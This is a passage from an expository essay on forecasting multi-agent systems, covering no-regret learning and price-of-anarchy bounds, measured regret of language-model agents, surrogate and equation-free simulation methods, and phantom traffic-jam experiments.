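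The long-run frequencies of no-regret play approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over joint outcomes under which no player could lower their expected cost by committing in advance to one action. In an example of Roughgarden's, four players each choose one of six numbered roads, and each road takes as many minutes as it has users. The best outcome is four different roads and one minute each. If the players instead always fill either the three even roads or the three odd ones, with two sharing a road and the other two driving alone, and every such arrangement is equally likely, the average journey takes 1.5 minutes. A player who always took the same road would also average 1.5 minutes, because the other three players put an average of half a car on each road. So nobody has any regret, although a player who knew that the others were on even roads could take an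 odd one and arrive in a minute.

Regret is thus a lenient test of how well someone plays, so the theorem covers more kinds of behaviour. The theorem also allows any correlation between players. Mean-field equations can fail when individuals make the same mistake at the same time, but this bound holds even for thousands of copies of one program that always act alike, as long as each has vanishing regret.

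### Bounded averages and unpredictable paths

The paths that learners take can be extremely hard to predict. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studied two players who learn from experience in games with many moves. Over a large range of learning parameters, the players' strategies never settled, and some moved chaotically in so many dimensions that they were effectively random. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found that chaos becomes more likely as the number of players grows. That study drew the payoffs at random, so its results may not carry over to games with more structure. In congestion games, for instance, several kinds of learning are known to converge.

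Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that two learners with a suitable payoff table can imitate almost any system of differential equations. The learners follow *replicator dynamics*, in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the current average. In one example, the learners reproduce Lorenz's chaotic equations, the source of the "butterfly effect", while having no regret.

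A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, showed that these learners can carry out any computation, so it is undecidable whether play will ever get close to an equilibrium. Their construction starts from equations of degree 58 in 18 variables, and the game needs more actions than those equations have distinct terms. Ordinary games may be far easier to predict. The proof also assumes that learning is continuous, and the question remains open for learning in separate rounds.

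Regret stays bounded in all these games, so in the long run each player's average payoff is at least about as high as the best fixed action's, even where no algorithm can decide whether play will approach an equilibrium. If the game is smooth in Roughgarden's sense, the players' combined payoff is also bounded.

### Drivers who keep overreacting

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, found that average cost can exceed the price-of-anarchy prediction even with two simple roads. Each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, which makes the price of anarchy exactly 1. The drivers use *multiplicative weights*, a standard learning method. After each day, they multiply the probability of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its travel time, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The number ε is the step size. If a share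 *x* takes the first road today and its equilibrium share is *b*, tomorrow's share is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *a* increases with both the step size and the total traffic. If the two roads are identical, *b* is one half, and traffic settles at an even split as long as *a* is at most 8. Above 8, it ends up alternating between two lopsided splits from almost any start. The formula gives these results:

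| *a* | Long-run share on the first road | Average travel time relative to the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 14% and 86% on alternate days | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1% and 99% on alternate days | 1.97 |

If one road is faster than the other, enough traffic makes each road's share of it vary chaotically from day to day. In every case, each road's average share over time exactly equals its equilibrium value. An official who looked only at average traffic counts would conclude that the roads were in equilibrium.

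Roughgarden's theorem doesn't apply to these drivers because it assumes vanishing regret. Nearly all of them switch roads each day, so they keep meeting on the same one. A driver who always took the first road would find it almost empty every other day and would nearly halve their average travel time. With a fixed step size, the drivers keep overreacting, so their regret never vanishes.

Reducing the step size over time makes regret vanish, but possibly very slowly. With two roads, the usual guarantee limits average regret after *T* days to roughly the worst possible travel time multiplied by √(ln 2/*T*), which takes about 19 years of daily trips to fall below 1 per cent of the worst travel time. This guarantee is for the worst case, so learning may be much faster in practice. However, Chotibut and colleagues also show that traffic growing in proportion to √*T* can cancel out the shrinking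 steps and keep the system chaotic forever. They cite simulations of 20 devices choosing between three wireless networks, in which learning methods of this type failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choices.

A forecaster who can measure regret doesn't have to assume that it is zero. If players' costs are at most a fraction *r* higher than those of any fixed action, Roughgarden shows that the bound becomes

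(1 + *r*)λ / (1 − (1 + *r*)μ)

With λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, a regret of 10 per cent raises the bound from 1.33 to 1.52. When *a* is 10, the drivers in the table spend 50 per cent longer on the road than if they had stuck to one route, so the bound rises to 2.4, above the actual ratio of 1.5. This bound is looser, but it holds for drivers who never stop overreacting.

### Payoffs, bystanders and disruptive players

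The agents don't need to know the payoffs in advance. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* describes methods that achieve low regret even if each player sees only the payoff of the action they chose. But the forecaster has to know enough about the cost functions to check smoothness. For example, mistaking *x*⁴ for *x* on Pigou's narrow road would give a bound of 1.33 when the true ratio is 2.15.

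Players may also have private payoffs, as bidders in an auction do. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden 2014) extends the bounds to this case if the payoffs are statistically independent. The bounds do not always hold if the payoffs are correlated, for example because the same news story makes every bidder want an item more.

If some players don't try to minimise their regret, what can be guaranteed depends on the game. Roughgarden describes a class of games, including one in which firms choose where to build, where the total benefit is still at least half of what the regret-minimising players could achieve on their own, whatever the others do. In congestion games the guarantee is much weaker, because the bound includes a term that depends on what the others do.

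For safety, the most serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the players' own costs. Theorems of this kind can limit the harm that agents do to each other without limiting the harm they do to bystanders. Suppose that two roads both take exactly an hour and one passes a school. Drivers don't care which they use, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to pass the school. The price of anarchy is 1, because the total cost leaves out the harm that exhaust fumes do to the children. We could add the children as players with no choices, but then the ratio would grow without limit as the fumes became more harmful.

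The bound also applies to an average over time. In a game where costs can become very large, a long series of good days can offset one catastrophic day and keep the average within the bound.

### Regret in language-model agents

Whether these bounds apply to language-model agents depends partly on how much regret such agents have. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measured this in two settings. In the first, an agent repeatedly chose between options whose losses changed over time, either arbitrarily or in a pattern. In the second, agents played both well-known and randomly generated games repeatedly against each other. Total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in the repeated games and for a large portion of the loss sequences, so average regret per round fell.

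This is encouraging, but the experiments used the easiest kind of feedback, in which the agent learns after each round what result every option would have produced. An agent at work usually sees only the result of the option it chose. A finite experiment also can't establish that regret will keep falling, and the results are from early 2024, so they don't cover the models that companies deploy now. For a particular system, it would be safer to measure the agents' regret in the task they perform and use that number in the formula for *r*.

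Even agents with no regret could ruin a shared resource, because the theorem assumes that the game is the same in every round. In the simulated fishery described earlier, each month's catch affects how many fish there are the next month. Regret, as defined here, compares an agent's catch with what it could have caught from the fish that were there at the time. An agent that took as much as it could every month would therefore have no regret, even if it emptied the lake.

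## Surrogate models and equation-free computation

Often nobody can derive an equation or a bound from the agents' rules, but a working simulation exists and the only problem is how much computation it takes to run. Researchers reduce this computation in two main ways. They can fit a *surrogate model*, also called an emulator, to the inputs and outputs of a limited number of runs, which gives them a fast statistical approximation of the simulation. Or they can use *equation-free* methods, which run the simulation only in short bursts and extrapolate between them.

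### Fitting a surrogate model

*Simulation Intelligence* (2021) describes an emulator as "a model of a model". Its inputs are the simulation's parameters, such as how infectious a disease is, and its output is a summary of the result, such as the probability of an outbreak. Building one takes four steps:

1. **Choose the settings to run.** Trying ten values of each of eight parameters would take 100 million settings. A *Latin hypercube* needs far fewer. To choose 5,000 settings, for example, one divides each parameter's range into 5,000 intervals and uses every interval once, in random combinations. *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* (2016) cites a tentative rule of at least ten settings per parameter.
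2. **Run the simulation at each setting.** If the simulation involves chance, each setting needs several runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (2024) recommends modelling both the average result and its variance, because some settings give much more variable results than others.
3. **Fit the surrogate model** to the results.
4. **Test it on new settings.** Where its errors are likely to be large, add runs and fit it again.

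The usual choice for step 3 is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. A formula specifies how the correlation between two results falls with the distance between their settings. Suppose that outbreaks occur in 20 per cent of runs at one level of infectivity and 80 per cent at a higher one. Before seeing these results, we expected 50 per cent at every level, with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the correlation falls exponentially with distance and is 0.9 between either level and the midpoint between them, the prediction for the midpoint is 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Running the simulation at the midpoint would remove this uncertainty, apart from chance variation between runs, and reduce the standard deviation to at most 7 points elsewhere between the two levels.

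These error estimates are only as accurate as the assumed correlation. *Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations* (2020) found that Gaussian processes can perform poorly on even moderately complex agent-based models. A neural network, which adjusts many internal weights until its outputs match the runs, can fit more irregular results. But reliable error estimates are harder to get from a neural network, which makes it harder to decide where to add runs.

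### An epidemic model with eight parameters

Langmüller, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian process emulation for exploring complex infectious disease models*, simulated a disease loosely based on dengue. Their model has 10,000 homes, whose residents visit other homes and can catch the infection wherever an infectious person was the day before. Eight parameters control infectivity, seasons, movement and social structure. The researchers fitted separate Gaussian processes to the probability of an outbreak, the largest share of people infectious at once, and the outbreak's duration.

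Training the surrogate model for outbreak probability began with 5,000 parameter settings, and each of 15 rounds added 1,000 more. Uncertainty is often greatest at the edges of the parameter ranges, where more data may not help much, so only half of the new settings were chosen by uncertainty alone. The selection of the other half also favoured intermediate predictions. Each setting took 100 simulation runs, which made four million runs in total, including those for 20,000 further settings used for checking and testing.

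It could then make about 100,000 predictions a second. Langmüller and colleagues used it to measure how much each parameter matters, which took 9.4 million predictions, or about a minute and a half of computing. The same analysis with the original model would have needed 944 million runs and, at the speed they report, tens of thousands of processor hours. Average infectivity alone accounted for about half the variation in each of the three outcomes.

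On 10,000 settings not used to train the surrogate models, the typical error was 6 percentage points for outbreak probability, 4 percentage points for the peak, and about 17 per cent for duration. The predictions were least reliable for weak and long epidemics, where chance matters more, and they sometimes greatly overestimated the peak.

The surrogate models were much worse at predicting real outbreaks. After calibration on Colombian dengue data, the typical error for 449 other outbreaks was about as large as the average peak. A simple regression using the municipality and the time of year ranked the outbreaks slightly better. The main problem was probably the original simulator, which leaves out mosquitoes and existing immunity. As *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* points out, a surrogate model keeps the scientific assumptions of the simulator it imitates.

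Other surrogate models save different amounts of computing time. *Gaussian process emulation to improve efficiency of computationally intensive multidisease models* cites a surrogate for microbial communities that was about 220 times faster than the simulation and explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance, depending on the output. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) used surrogates to screen parameter values before running the full simulation. In a well-known market model, all the surrogates significantly reduced computing time. They generally preserved the accuracy of the estimated parameters but did not systematically improve it.

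### Leaping between short bursts

Kevrekidis, Gear and colleagues, in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, start from the idea that a macrostate may follow an equation that nobody can write down. Solving an equation by computer only requires its value at particular points, and a short simulation can supply those values. Their method repeats four steps:

1. **Lift.** Build a population of individuals that has the desired macrostate.
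2. **Run** the simulation for a short time.
3. **Restrict.** Calculate the macrostate at two moments near the end of the burst.
4. **Leap.** Assume that the macrostate keeps changing at the same rate, and extrapolate.

We can test this on the SIS model from the section on mean-field equations, because the answer is easy to check. The population is 10,000 people who meet at random, with β = 2 and γ = 1. To lift a macrostate of 10 per cent infected, we infect 1,000 people chosen at random. An average run has 1,082 infected people after 0.1 units of time and 1,170 after 0.2, a rise of about 87 (calculated before rounding). Extrapolating at that rate over the next 0.3 units adds three times as many and gives 1,431 at time 0.5. Simulating the whole period gives 1,459, so we skipped three-fifths of the simulation and the result is off by 2 per cent. The next cycle starts by infecting 1,431 people.

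A single burst would be less reliable, because chance typically shifts the increase of 87 by about 17 in either direction, and the leap triples that error. Averaging 100 bursts reduces the error to a tenth. Kevrekidis and colleagues call reducing this noise "crucial", but doing so can use up much of the computation saved if one long run would otherwise have been enough.

Lifting is harder when individuals have a fixed network of contacts. Infecting people at random leaves out the clusters of cases that a real epidemic would have formed. The simulation has to run long enough for such details to adjust to the macrostate before anyone measures the rate of change. Kevrekidis and colleagues call this adjustment *healing*.

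### Finding states that ordinary runs never show

The same bursts can locate steady states, where the macrostate stops changing. A computer searches for a macrostate that a burst leaves unchanged, instead of waiting for a run to settle. This also works for *unstable* steady states, where small disturbances grow. Ordinary runs move away from these states and so almost never show them.

In the earlier bank example, one unstable state was at 50 per cent of customers withdrawing. Suppose bursts of a bank simulation follow the same function. Starting from 40 per cent, withdrawals fall by 4.8 points, and starting from 70 per cent they rise by 8.4. A straight line between these two changes crosses zero at 50.9 per cent. Repeating the calculation with a new burst from there brings the estimate closer to 50. Another method is to leap backwards in time, which moves a system with one macroscopic variable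 towards the unstable state. *Multiscale modelling of microscale heterogeneous systems* (2019) describes how this can be done using only forward simulation.

Unstable states matter for safety because they can mark how large a shock the system can absorb. As a parameter changes, a stable state and an unstable one may approach each other, merge and disappear. Past this *tipping point*, the system has to move somewhere else. A computer can find this point by following both states as it varies the parameter.

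*Task-oriented machine learning surrogates for tipping points of agent-based models* (Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of finding tipping points in two models. The first has 50,000 traders, each with a mood between −1 and 1 that random good and bad news moves up or down. A trader buys when their mood reaches 1 and sells when it reaches −1, and the mood then resets to zero. Good news arrives more often when more traders are buying, so traders tend to imitate one another, and a parameter *g* sets how strongly they do. When *g* is above the tipping point, everyone rushes to buy. The second model is an epidemic among 10,000 people on a random network, where nearly everyone becomes infected past the tipping point.

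| Method | Critical imitation strength, traders | Critical infection probability, epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Equation derived from the rules | 41.90 | 0.166 |
| Equation-free method | 45.60 | 0.289 |
| Neural networks that learn an equation for the population | 45.34 and 45.77 | 0.304 |
| Neural network that learns a noisy equation for one variable | 45.77 | 0.294 |

Direct simulations of the traders put the tipping point at about 45.5, so the equation-free and learned estimates are much more accurate than the derived one. However, one of the two networks for the trader population failed to trace the unstable states accurately. Simulated markets run away very quickly near those states, which makes it hard to collect training data there.

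Just below the tipping point, chance can still start a bubble. Fabiani and colleagues estimated how long this takes by simulating 10,000 histories with the one-variable equation. That took 34 minutes, about 800 times faster than the full model, which needed 18.6 days of computing. But the equation underestimated the wait. At *g* = 45.25 it gave an average of 84 units of time, while the full model gave 434. Its estimate for the epidemic was also too short, by a factor of about four.

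The comparison of computing times used the equation at *g* = 43.75, where its average wait was close to the full model's at 45.25. A forecaster without the full model's results wouldn't know to make this adjustment. Fabiani and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to small errors in the tipping point, which change the wait exponentially. But for the traders, the equation's tipping point is slightly higher than the equation-free method's, which should make the wait longer. The equation may instead have overestimated the random fluctuations.

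*Next Generation Equation-Free Multiscale Modelling of Crowd Dynamics via Machine Learning* (2025) applies similar methods to crowds. It compresses the density of a simulated crowd into a few coordinates and learns how they change. The step that converts the predictions back into a density map conserves the total number of people, which a learned model doesn't automatically do.

### Where the methods fail

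Both methods need macroscopic variables that contain enough information. Take the earlier example of an infection spreading along a line, now with 100,000 people, an infection rate of 1.5 per neighbour and a recovery rate of 1. If 1,000 infected people are scattered at random, cases at first grow by about 1,970 per unit of time. If the same 1,000 form one unbroken row, the infection can spread only at its ends, and cases at first fall by 997 per unit of time. So the share infected doesn't even determine whether the epidemic is growing. Lifting the same macrostate in two different ways can reveal this problem. Kevrekidis and colleagues discuss surface reactions where the remedy is to track neighbouring pairs as well.

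Equation-free methods also work best when fast and slow changes are clearly separated. Suppose a disturbance halves at every short step, and each extrapolation skips nine steps. With two short steps before each extrapolation, the disturbance doubles every cycle, and the calculation soon becomes useless. With six, the disturbance shrinks to an eighth of its size. If healing is slow, the bursts have to be so long that there is little left to skip. *Convergence of equation-free methods in the case of finite time scale separation* (2017) proves that a modified method converges even without a very large separation, if healing lasts long enough. The method looks for a macrostate that, after healing, matches the result of a longer run.

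Rare events cause more trouble for surrogate models. An event that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 runs, and the fitted model may then treat it as impossible. Langmüller and colleagues replaced any setting that produced fewer than 100 outbreaks in 2,000 attempts, so their models of peak and duration had almost no data on settings where outbreaks occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Once an event has appeared in a run, researchers can sometimes collect the missing data by restarting the model from snapshots of that run. In the preprint of their study, *Tasks Makyth Models* (2023), Fabiani and colleagues describe restarting the trader model from 25 snapshots of a run that ended in a bubble.

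A surrogate model can also become useless when the agents' rules change. *Leveraging mathematical models of disease dynamics and machine learning* describes its malaria emulator as "very specific" to the components that varied in the simulations. A new kind of behaviour that the parameters didn't cover requires new training runs. Equation-free methods adapt more easily because each simulation burst uses the current rules, although the old macroscopic variables may no longer be enough to describe the system. These methods also don't correct errors in the rules.

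### Do these methods avoid simulation?

The dengue model provides the best argument that surrogate models only spread the computation of simulation over many predictions. Its four million runs supported 9.4 million predictions, or less than half a run per prediction, but someone with a question about one setting would do better to run the model 100 times. A fitted model also isn't a derivation in Bedau's sense, and neither are the statistical laws of the Game of Life. Equation-free methods still update every individual during their bursts of simulation.

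On the other hand, the SIS calculation reached time 0.5 without simulating most of the time in between, and the search for unstable states found states that would not appear if one waited for a run to settle. The trader results are also hard to describe as stored answers because, according to the preprint, the researchers trained the one-variable equation on 550 runs restarted from the snapshots, then used it to generate 10,000 new histories.

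This second argument seems right about equation-free methods, and about learned equations to the extent that they are accurate. Both show that predicting a macrostate approximately doesn't always require simulating the whole path to it. They don't refute Bedau's claim, which concerns exact derivations, and they provide no faster way to compute the exact state of Rule 110. Surrogate models like the one for dengue mostly spread the computation for the initial simulations over many predictions, which still saves a lot of computing time for anyone who has to compare thousands of policies.

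## Phantom traffic jams as a test case

Researchers have tested most of the shortcuts described so far mainly against simulations, but predictions about traffic can be tested on real drivers. A *phantom jam* forms without an accident, a lane closure or any other visible cause. Physicists derived the conditions for phantom jams from rules for individual drivers more than a decade before an experiment confirmed that such jams form. The simplest models put every car in a single lane, so drivers choose only their speed, not their road as in the routing games.

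### The optimal velocity model

Dirk Helbing's review, *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, describes a model that Masako Bando and colleagues published in 1995. Each driver has a desired speed *V* that depends only on the gap to the car ahead, and adjusts towards it at a rate *a*. If *x*ₙ is the position of car *n* and car *n* + 1 is the one in front, then

d²*x*ₙ/d*t*² = *a*[*V*(*x*ₙ₊₁ − *x*ₙ) − d*x*ₙ/d*t*]

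The left-hand side is the car's acceleration, and the bracket is the difference between the desired and actual speeds. If *a* is 1 per second and the desired speed stays fixed, a driver makes up 63 per cent of the difference in the first second.

Suppose the cars drive around a ring, all with the same gap *h* and the same speed *V*(*h*). Every driver is then at their desired speed, so this even flow continues unless something disturbs it. Whether it survives a small disturbance depends on *a* and on the slope *V*′(*h*), which measures how much faster drivers want to go for each extra metre of gap.

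### Following a small disturbance

Let *y*ₙ be the distance between car *n* and the place it would have in even flow. If these distances are small, the driver's desired speed changes by *V*′(*h*) times the change in the gap, so

acceleration of *y*ₙ = *a*[*V*′(*h*)(*y*ₙ₊₁ − *y*ₙ) − velocity of *y*ₙ]

To find the border between stable and unstable flow, we look for a wave that neither grows nor fades.

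1. Try *y*ₙ = cos(*ωt* + *θn*). Every car swings back and forth at the same frequency *ω*, and neighbours are out of step by an angle *θ*. A small *θ* means a long wave that covers many cars.
2. Put this into the equation. The sine terms balance only if *ω* = *V*′ sin *θ*, and the cosine terms only if *ω*² = *aV*′(1 − cos *θ*).
3. Square the first condition and set it equal to the second. Since sin² *θ* = (1 − cos *θ*)(1 + cos *θ*), this leaves *a* = *V*′(1 + cos *θ*).
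4. If *a* is very large, drivers reach their desired speed almost at once, each car's displacement moves towards that of the car ahead, and the disturbance averages out. The wave therefore fades when *a* is above the value in step 3 and grows when *a* is below it.

The factor 1 + cos *θ* is always less than 2 and comes closest to 2 for the longest waves. If *a* is at least 2*V*′, every wave fades. If it is smaller, long enough waves grow. On a long road, even flow is therefore unstable when

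*V*′(*h*) > *a*/2

*Influence of the number of predecessors in interaction within acceleration-based flow models* (2017) derives the same condition for each wave on a ring with a finite number of cars. The longest wave on a ring of 22 cars has *θ* = 360°/22, so the border is at *a* = 1.96*V*′ instead of 2*V*′.

One example is *V*(*h*) = tanh(*h* − 2) + tanh 2, an S-shaped curve that gives a desired speed of zero at zero gap and levels off at about 1.96 for large gaps. It is steepest at *h* = 2, where its slope is exactly 1, so evenly spaced traffic with that gap is unstable for any *a* below 2. If *a* is 1, the flow is unstable wherever the slope exceeds one half, which is for gaps between 1.12 and 2.88, and stable at smaller and larger gaps. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) reports that with realistic speed curves, too, traffic tends to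 be unstable at medium densities and stable at low and high ones, where speed hardly changes with the gap.

The calculation also gives the speed of a small, long wave. Since *ω* is close to *V*′*θ*, the wave passes back through the line at *V*′ cars per unit of time, while the cars themselves move forwards at speed *V*. The wave's speed along the road is therefore *V* − *hV*′. In the example this is 0.96 − 2, or about −1.04, so the wave moves backwards although every car moves forwards.

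All of this assumes small disturbances, and the formula doesn't describe the jam that eventually results. One has to run the model to see that. *A Saturation-Based Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2025) did so for a variant with 100 cars on a ring, at one setting on each side of the variant's own stability threshold. Unlike real cars in jams, the cars in the unstable runs slowed down but never quite stopped, because the variant's speed curve is positive at every gap.

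### Jams from random hesitation

The optimal velocity model contains no chance. A single disturbance from outside is enough to start a jam, and the rules do the rest. The Nagel–Schreckenberg automaton of 1992 instead makes random hesitation part of the rules. The road is a row of cells, and at each tick:

1. Every driver speeds up by one cell per tick, up to a maximum of, say, five.
2. Drivers with fewer empty cells in front than their speed slow down to that number.
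3. With some fixed probability, a moving driver slows by one more for no reason.
4. All cars move.

With a maximum speed of one and no random slowing, the model is Rule 184, the traffic model from the section on coarse-graining. Without step 3, evenly spaced cars would keep the same speed forever at any density.

Suppose that all cars travel at speed five with five empty cells between them, and one driver hesitates. The car behind now has four empty cells ahead and has to slow to four at the next tick. This restores its gap but shortens the gap behind it by one cell, so the slowdown passes back by one car per tick. A driver who hesitates while already braking drops to three, and the slowdown deepens. With six empty cells between cars, the spare cell would have absorbed the first hesitation, and no other car would have slowed. In this model, noise creates the jams and the density of cars determines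 whether they spread.

### Twenty-two cars on a ring

Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, tested the idea with real drivers. They used a mathematical model to choose a density at which even flow should be unstable, then put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres around, about one car every 10.5 metres. They asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h and follow the car ahead safely. The track was flat and had no junctions, narrow points or traffic lights.

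The cars went round evenly for a while. Then the gaps between them began to vary, more and more, until several cars had to stop briefly. The resulting jam contained about five cars and moved backwards round the ring at roughly 20 km/h, while the cars outside it drove at about 40 km/h. A run with 23 cars produced a jam that also moved backwards at roughly 20 km/h, and an aerial photograph published in 1974 shows a jam on a real highway doing the same.

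The speed at which the jam moves backward doesn't depend on its length, because cars leave from the front one at a time and each departure moves the front back by one place. If each stopped car occupies 7 metres and one leaves every 1.25 seconds, the front moves back at 5.6 metres per second, or about 20 km/h. The spacing and the interval are illustrative, but anyone could measure them with a tape measure and a stopwatch.

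Testing for a threshold requires more than one density, so Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) varied the number of cars in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*. They marked out a ring 314 metres around on the baseball field in the Nagoya Dome and ran 19 sessions with between 10 and 40 identical cars, driven in turn by 52 students. Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars or fewer, and jams formed with 28 to 34. The critical density was therefore between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre.

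On a Japanese expressway where free traffic moves at 120 km/h, jams begin at about 25 cars per kilometre. Free traffic in the dome moved at about 40 km/h. If drivers need three times the distance at three times the speed, the expressway figure corresponds to 75 cars per kilometre in the dome, close to the measured range.

However, in sessions with 28 to 30 cars, Tadaki and colleagues found both free and jammed flow at the same density. They take this as a sign of *metastability*, in which even flow survives small disturbances but not large ones. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, had already reported a short-lived even flow before the jam on the earlier ring. The condition *V*′ > *a*/2 applies only to small disturbances, so a driver who brakes hard could start a jam at a density where the formula predicts stable flow.

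The drivers were extremely cautious on the first day, and their speeds didn't vary more as the ring filled up. Tadaki and colleagues understandably used only the warm-up sessions from that day, but the same track and cars had no clear threshold when people drove this cautiously. The researchers also deliberately estimated the critical density without using any model, so their experiment confirms that a threshold exists but doesn't directly test the value *a*/2.

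### Damping the waves

If jams come from the way people follow each other, changing how one person drives might prevent them. Stern, Cui and colleagues tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). They told the drivers to imagine rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth out the waves on purpose. In each of three runs, they waited for a wave to appear and then changed how a single car drove.

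In the first run, a computer held that car at a set speed unless safety required it to slow down. In the second, a trained human driver did the same. In the third, the computer aimed for the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares the period when waves first appeared with the best period under control.

| Controlled car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
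|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, set speed | −81% | −43% | +14% |
| Human, set speed | −50% | −22% | +10% |
| Computer, own average speed | −55% | −28% | −3% |

Choosing the best period makes the results look better than they otherwise would, and the third method slightly reduced the flow of traffic. But the first run included a useful check. At a set speed of 7.5 metres per second, the average speed of the traffic, the wave almost vanished. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and a wave returned. The wave faded when the researchers went back to 7.5 and reappeared when they switched the controller off.

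The human driver's success suggests that training could help too. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) reports that drivers who took a course in smoother following used less fuel, as calculated from their movements, without a significant change in average speed. They also left larger gaps, so the group took up more road, which could be a problem on a busy highway.

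Waves are easy to damp on a ring because every wave has to pass the controlled car on each lap. In November 2022 researchers moved to Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes five days of tests with 100 specially equipped cars. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) calls the I-24 experiment the largest with automated vehicles on an open highway to that date.

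*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of one of these cars. The car's controller computed three accelerations, one to stay safe, one to approach a steady target speed and one to anticipate the car ahead, and used the lowest. Roadside cameras recorded the surrounding traffic as the car drove through a wave. Speed variance was 52 per cent lower among cars up to 400 metres behind it than among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead.

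The oscillations came back beyond about 600 metres behind the car. Over the full 1,400 metres behind it, the variance was 5 per cent higher than over the 1,400 metres ahead. The paper's introduction gives a reduction of half over that whole distance, which is inconsistent with its table. The controlled car removed the disturbance, but the stability condition suggests that new ones could grow because the drivers behind it still followed each other at an unstable density. If cars are 20 metres apart, 600 metres of lane holds 30 of them, so damping the waves everywhere might take about one controlled car in 30. That estimate relies on a single wave, and on a comparison between different cars at different points of it.

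The project's larger aim was to make freeway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fuel savings of over 15 per cent in numerical tests of traffic with large waves. The abstract of the trial's main overview, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* (2025), presents the trial as a demonstration and a guide for later experiments, and gives no figure for fuel saved by the traffic as a whole.

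More recently, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used over 500,000 vehicle trajectories from the same highway to study how much smoothing could reduce emissions. The cameras recorded that traffic in the summer of 2024, so the study does not measure the effect of the 100 cars.

### Which questions had answers

Of the five kinds of question from the first section, the formula answers the threshold question best. Given *V* and *a*, it identifies the densities at which even flow breaks down, without simulating any cars. It also answers a bound question. If *a* is more than twice the steepest slope of *V*, no small disturbance can grow at any density. But it requires measuring *V* and *a* first, and the cautious students in Nagoya show that both can change overnight.

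The state question has a good answer once a jam exists. A jam that moves back at 20 km/h will be two kilometres upstream in six minutes, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing which drivers will be in it. Before the jam exists, its time and place depend on which driver wobbles first and by how much. In the worked example with 22 cars and *a* = 1, the fastest-growing disturbance doubles about every nine units of time. An initial disturbance ten times smaller therefore delays the jam by about 30 units, and nobody can measure the wobbles of 22 drivers that precisely. In Stern's three runs, the first wave appeared after 79, 55 and 161 seconds.

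It is easier to predict whether a jam will ever form than when. On a ring, a jam is almost certain above the threshold because some disturbance is always present. On a highway, the distribution of jams can be estimated from past records without any model of drivers. For example, Interstate 24 has stop-and-go traffic every day at rush hour, according to Hayat and colleagues.

### Do highway jams start at bottlenecks?

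Some traffic engineers doubt that real jams are ever spontaneous. They think every jam starts at a bottleneck, such as a slip road, a tunnel or an uphill stretch, and that a jam seems spontaneous only to people who haven't traced it far enough along the road. They could also object that the ring experiments were artificial, because the experimenters fixed the density and no driver could leave or change lanes.

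Sugiyama and colleagues reply that a bottleneck is only a trigger. It raises the density above the critical value, and the instability then causes the jam. Their ring reached that density without a bottleneck and produced a jam that moved backward at the same speed as jams on highways.

The ring proves that jams can form without a bottleneck, but not that highways often reach the critical density without one. Settling that would require tracing many jams back to where they began. The two sides also partly answer different questions. The instability explains why dense traffic breaks up into waves and how fast they travel, while bottlenecks help explain why the same stretch of road jams every morning. A driver could therefore predict the location of the next jam better from a map of the slip roads than from *V*′(*h*).

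## What a simulation run is evidence of

The stability formula for traffic gives the density at which a phantom jam can begin, but to see the jam we have to simulate the cars or put real ones on a track. The ring experiments were evidence about drivers because drivers took part in them. A simulated jam consists only of numbers in a computer, so it is less obvious what we can learn from it about traffic.

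### Argument or experiment?

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, hold that we can learn about the world only through discovery or inference. Discovery means observing something, often after interfering with it. For example, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by suspending charged oil drops in an electric field, and his result depended on what the drops did. Inference means working out the consequences of what we already know or assume. A simulation has no contact with the system it is about, so Beisbart and Norton conclude that it must be an inference, which a machine carries out in a very large number of small steps.

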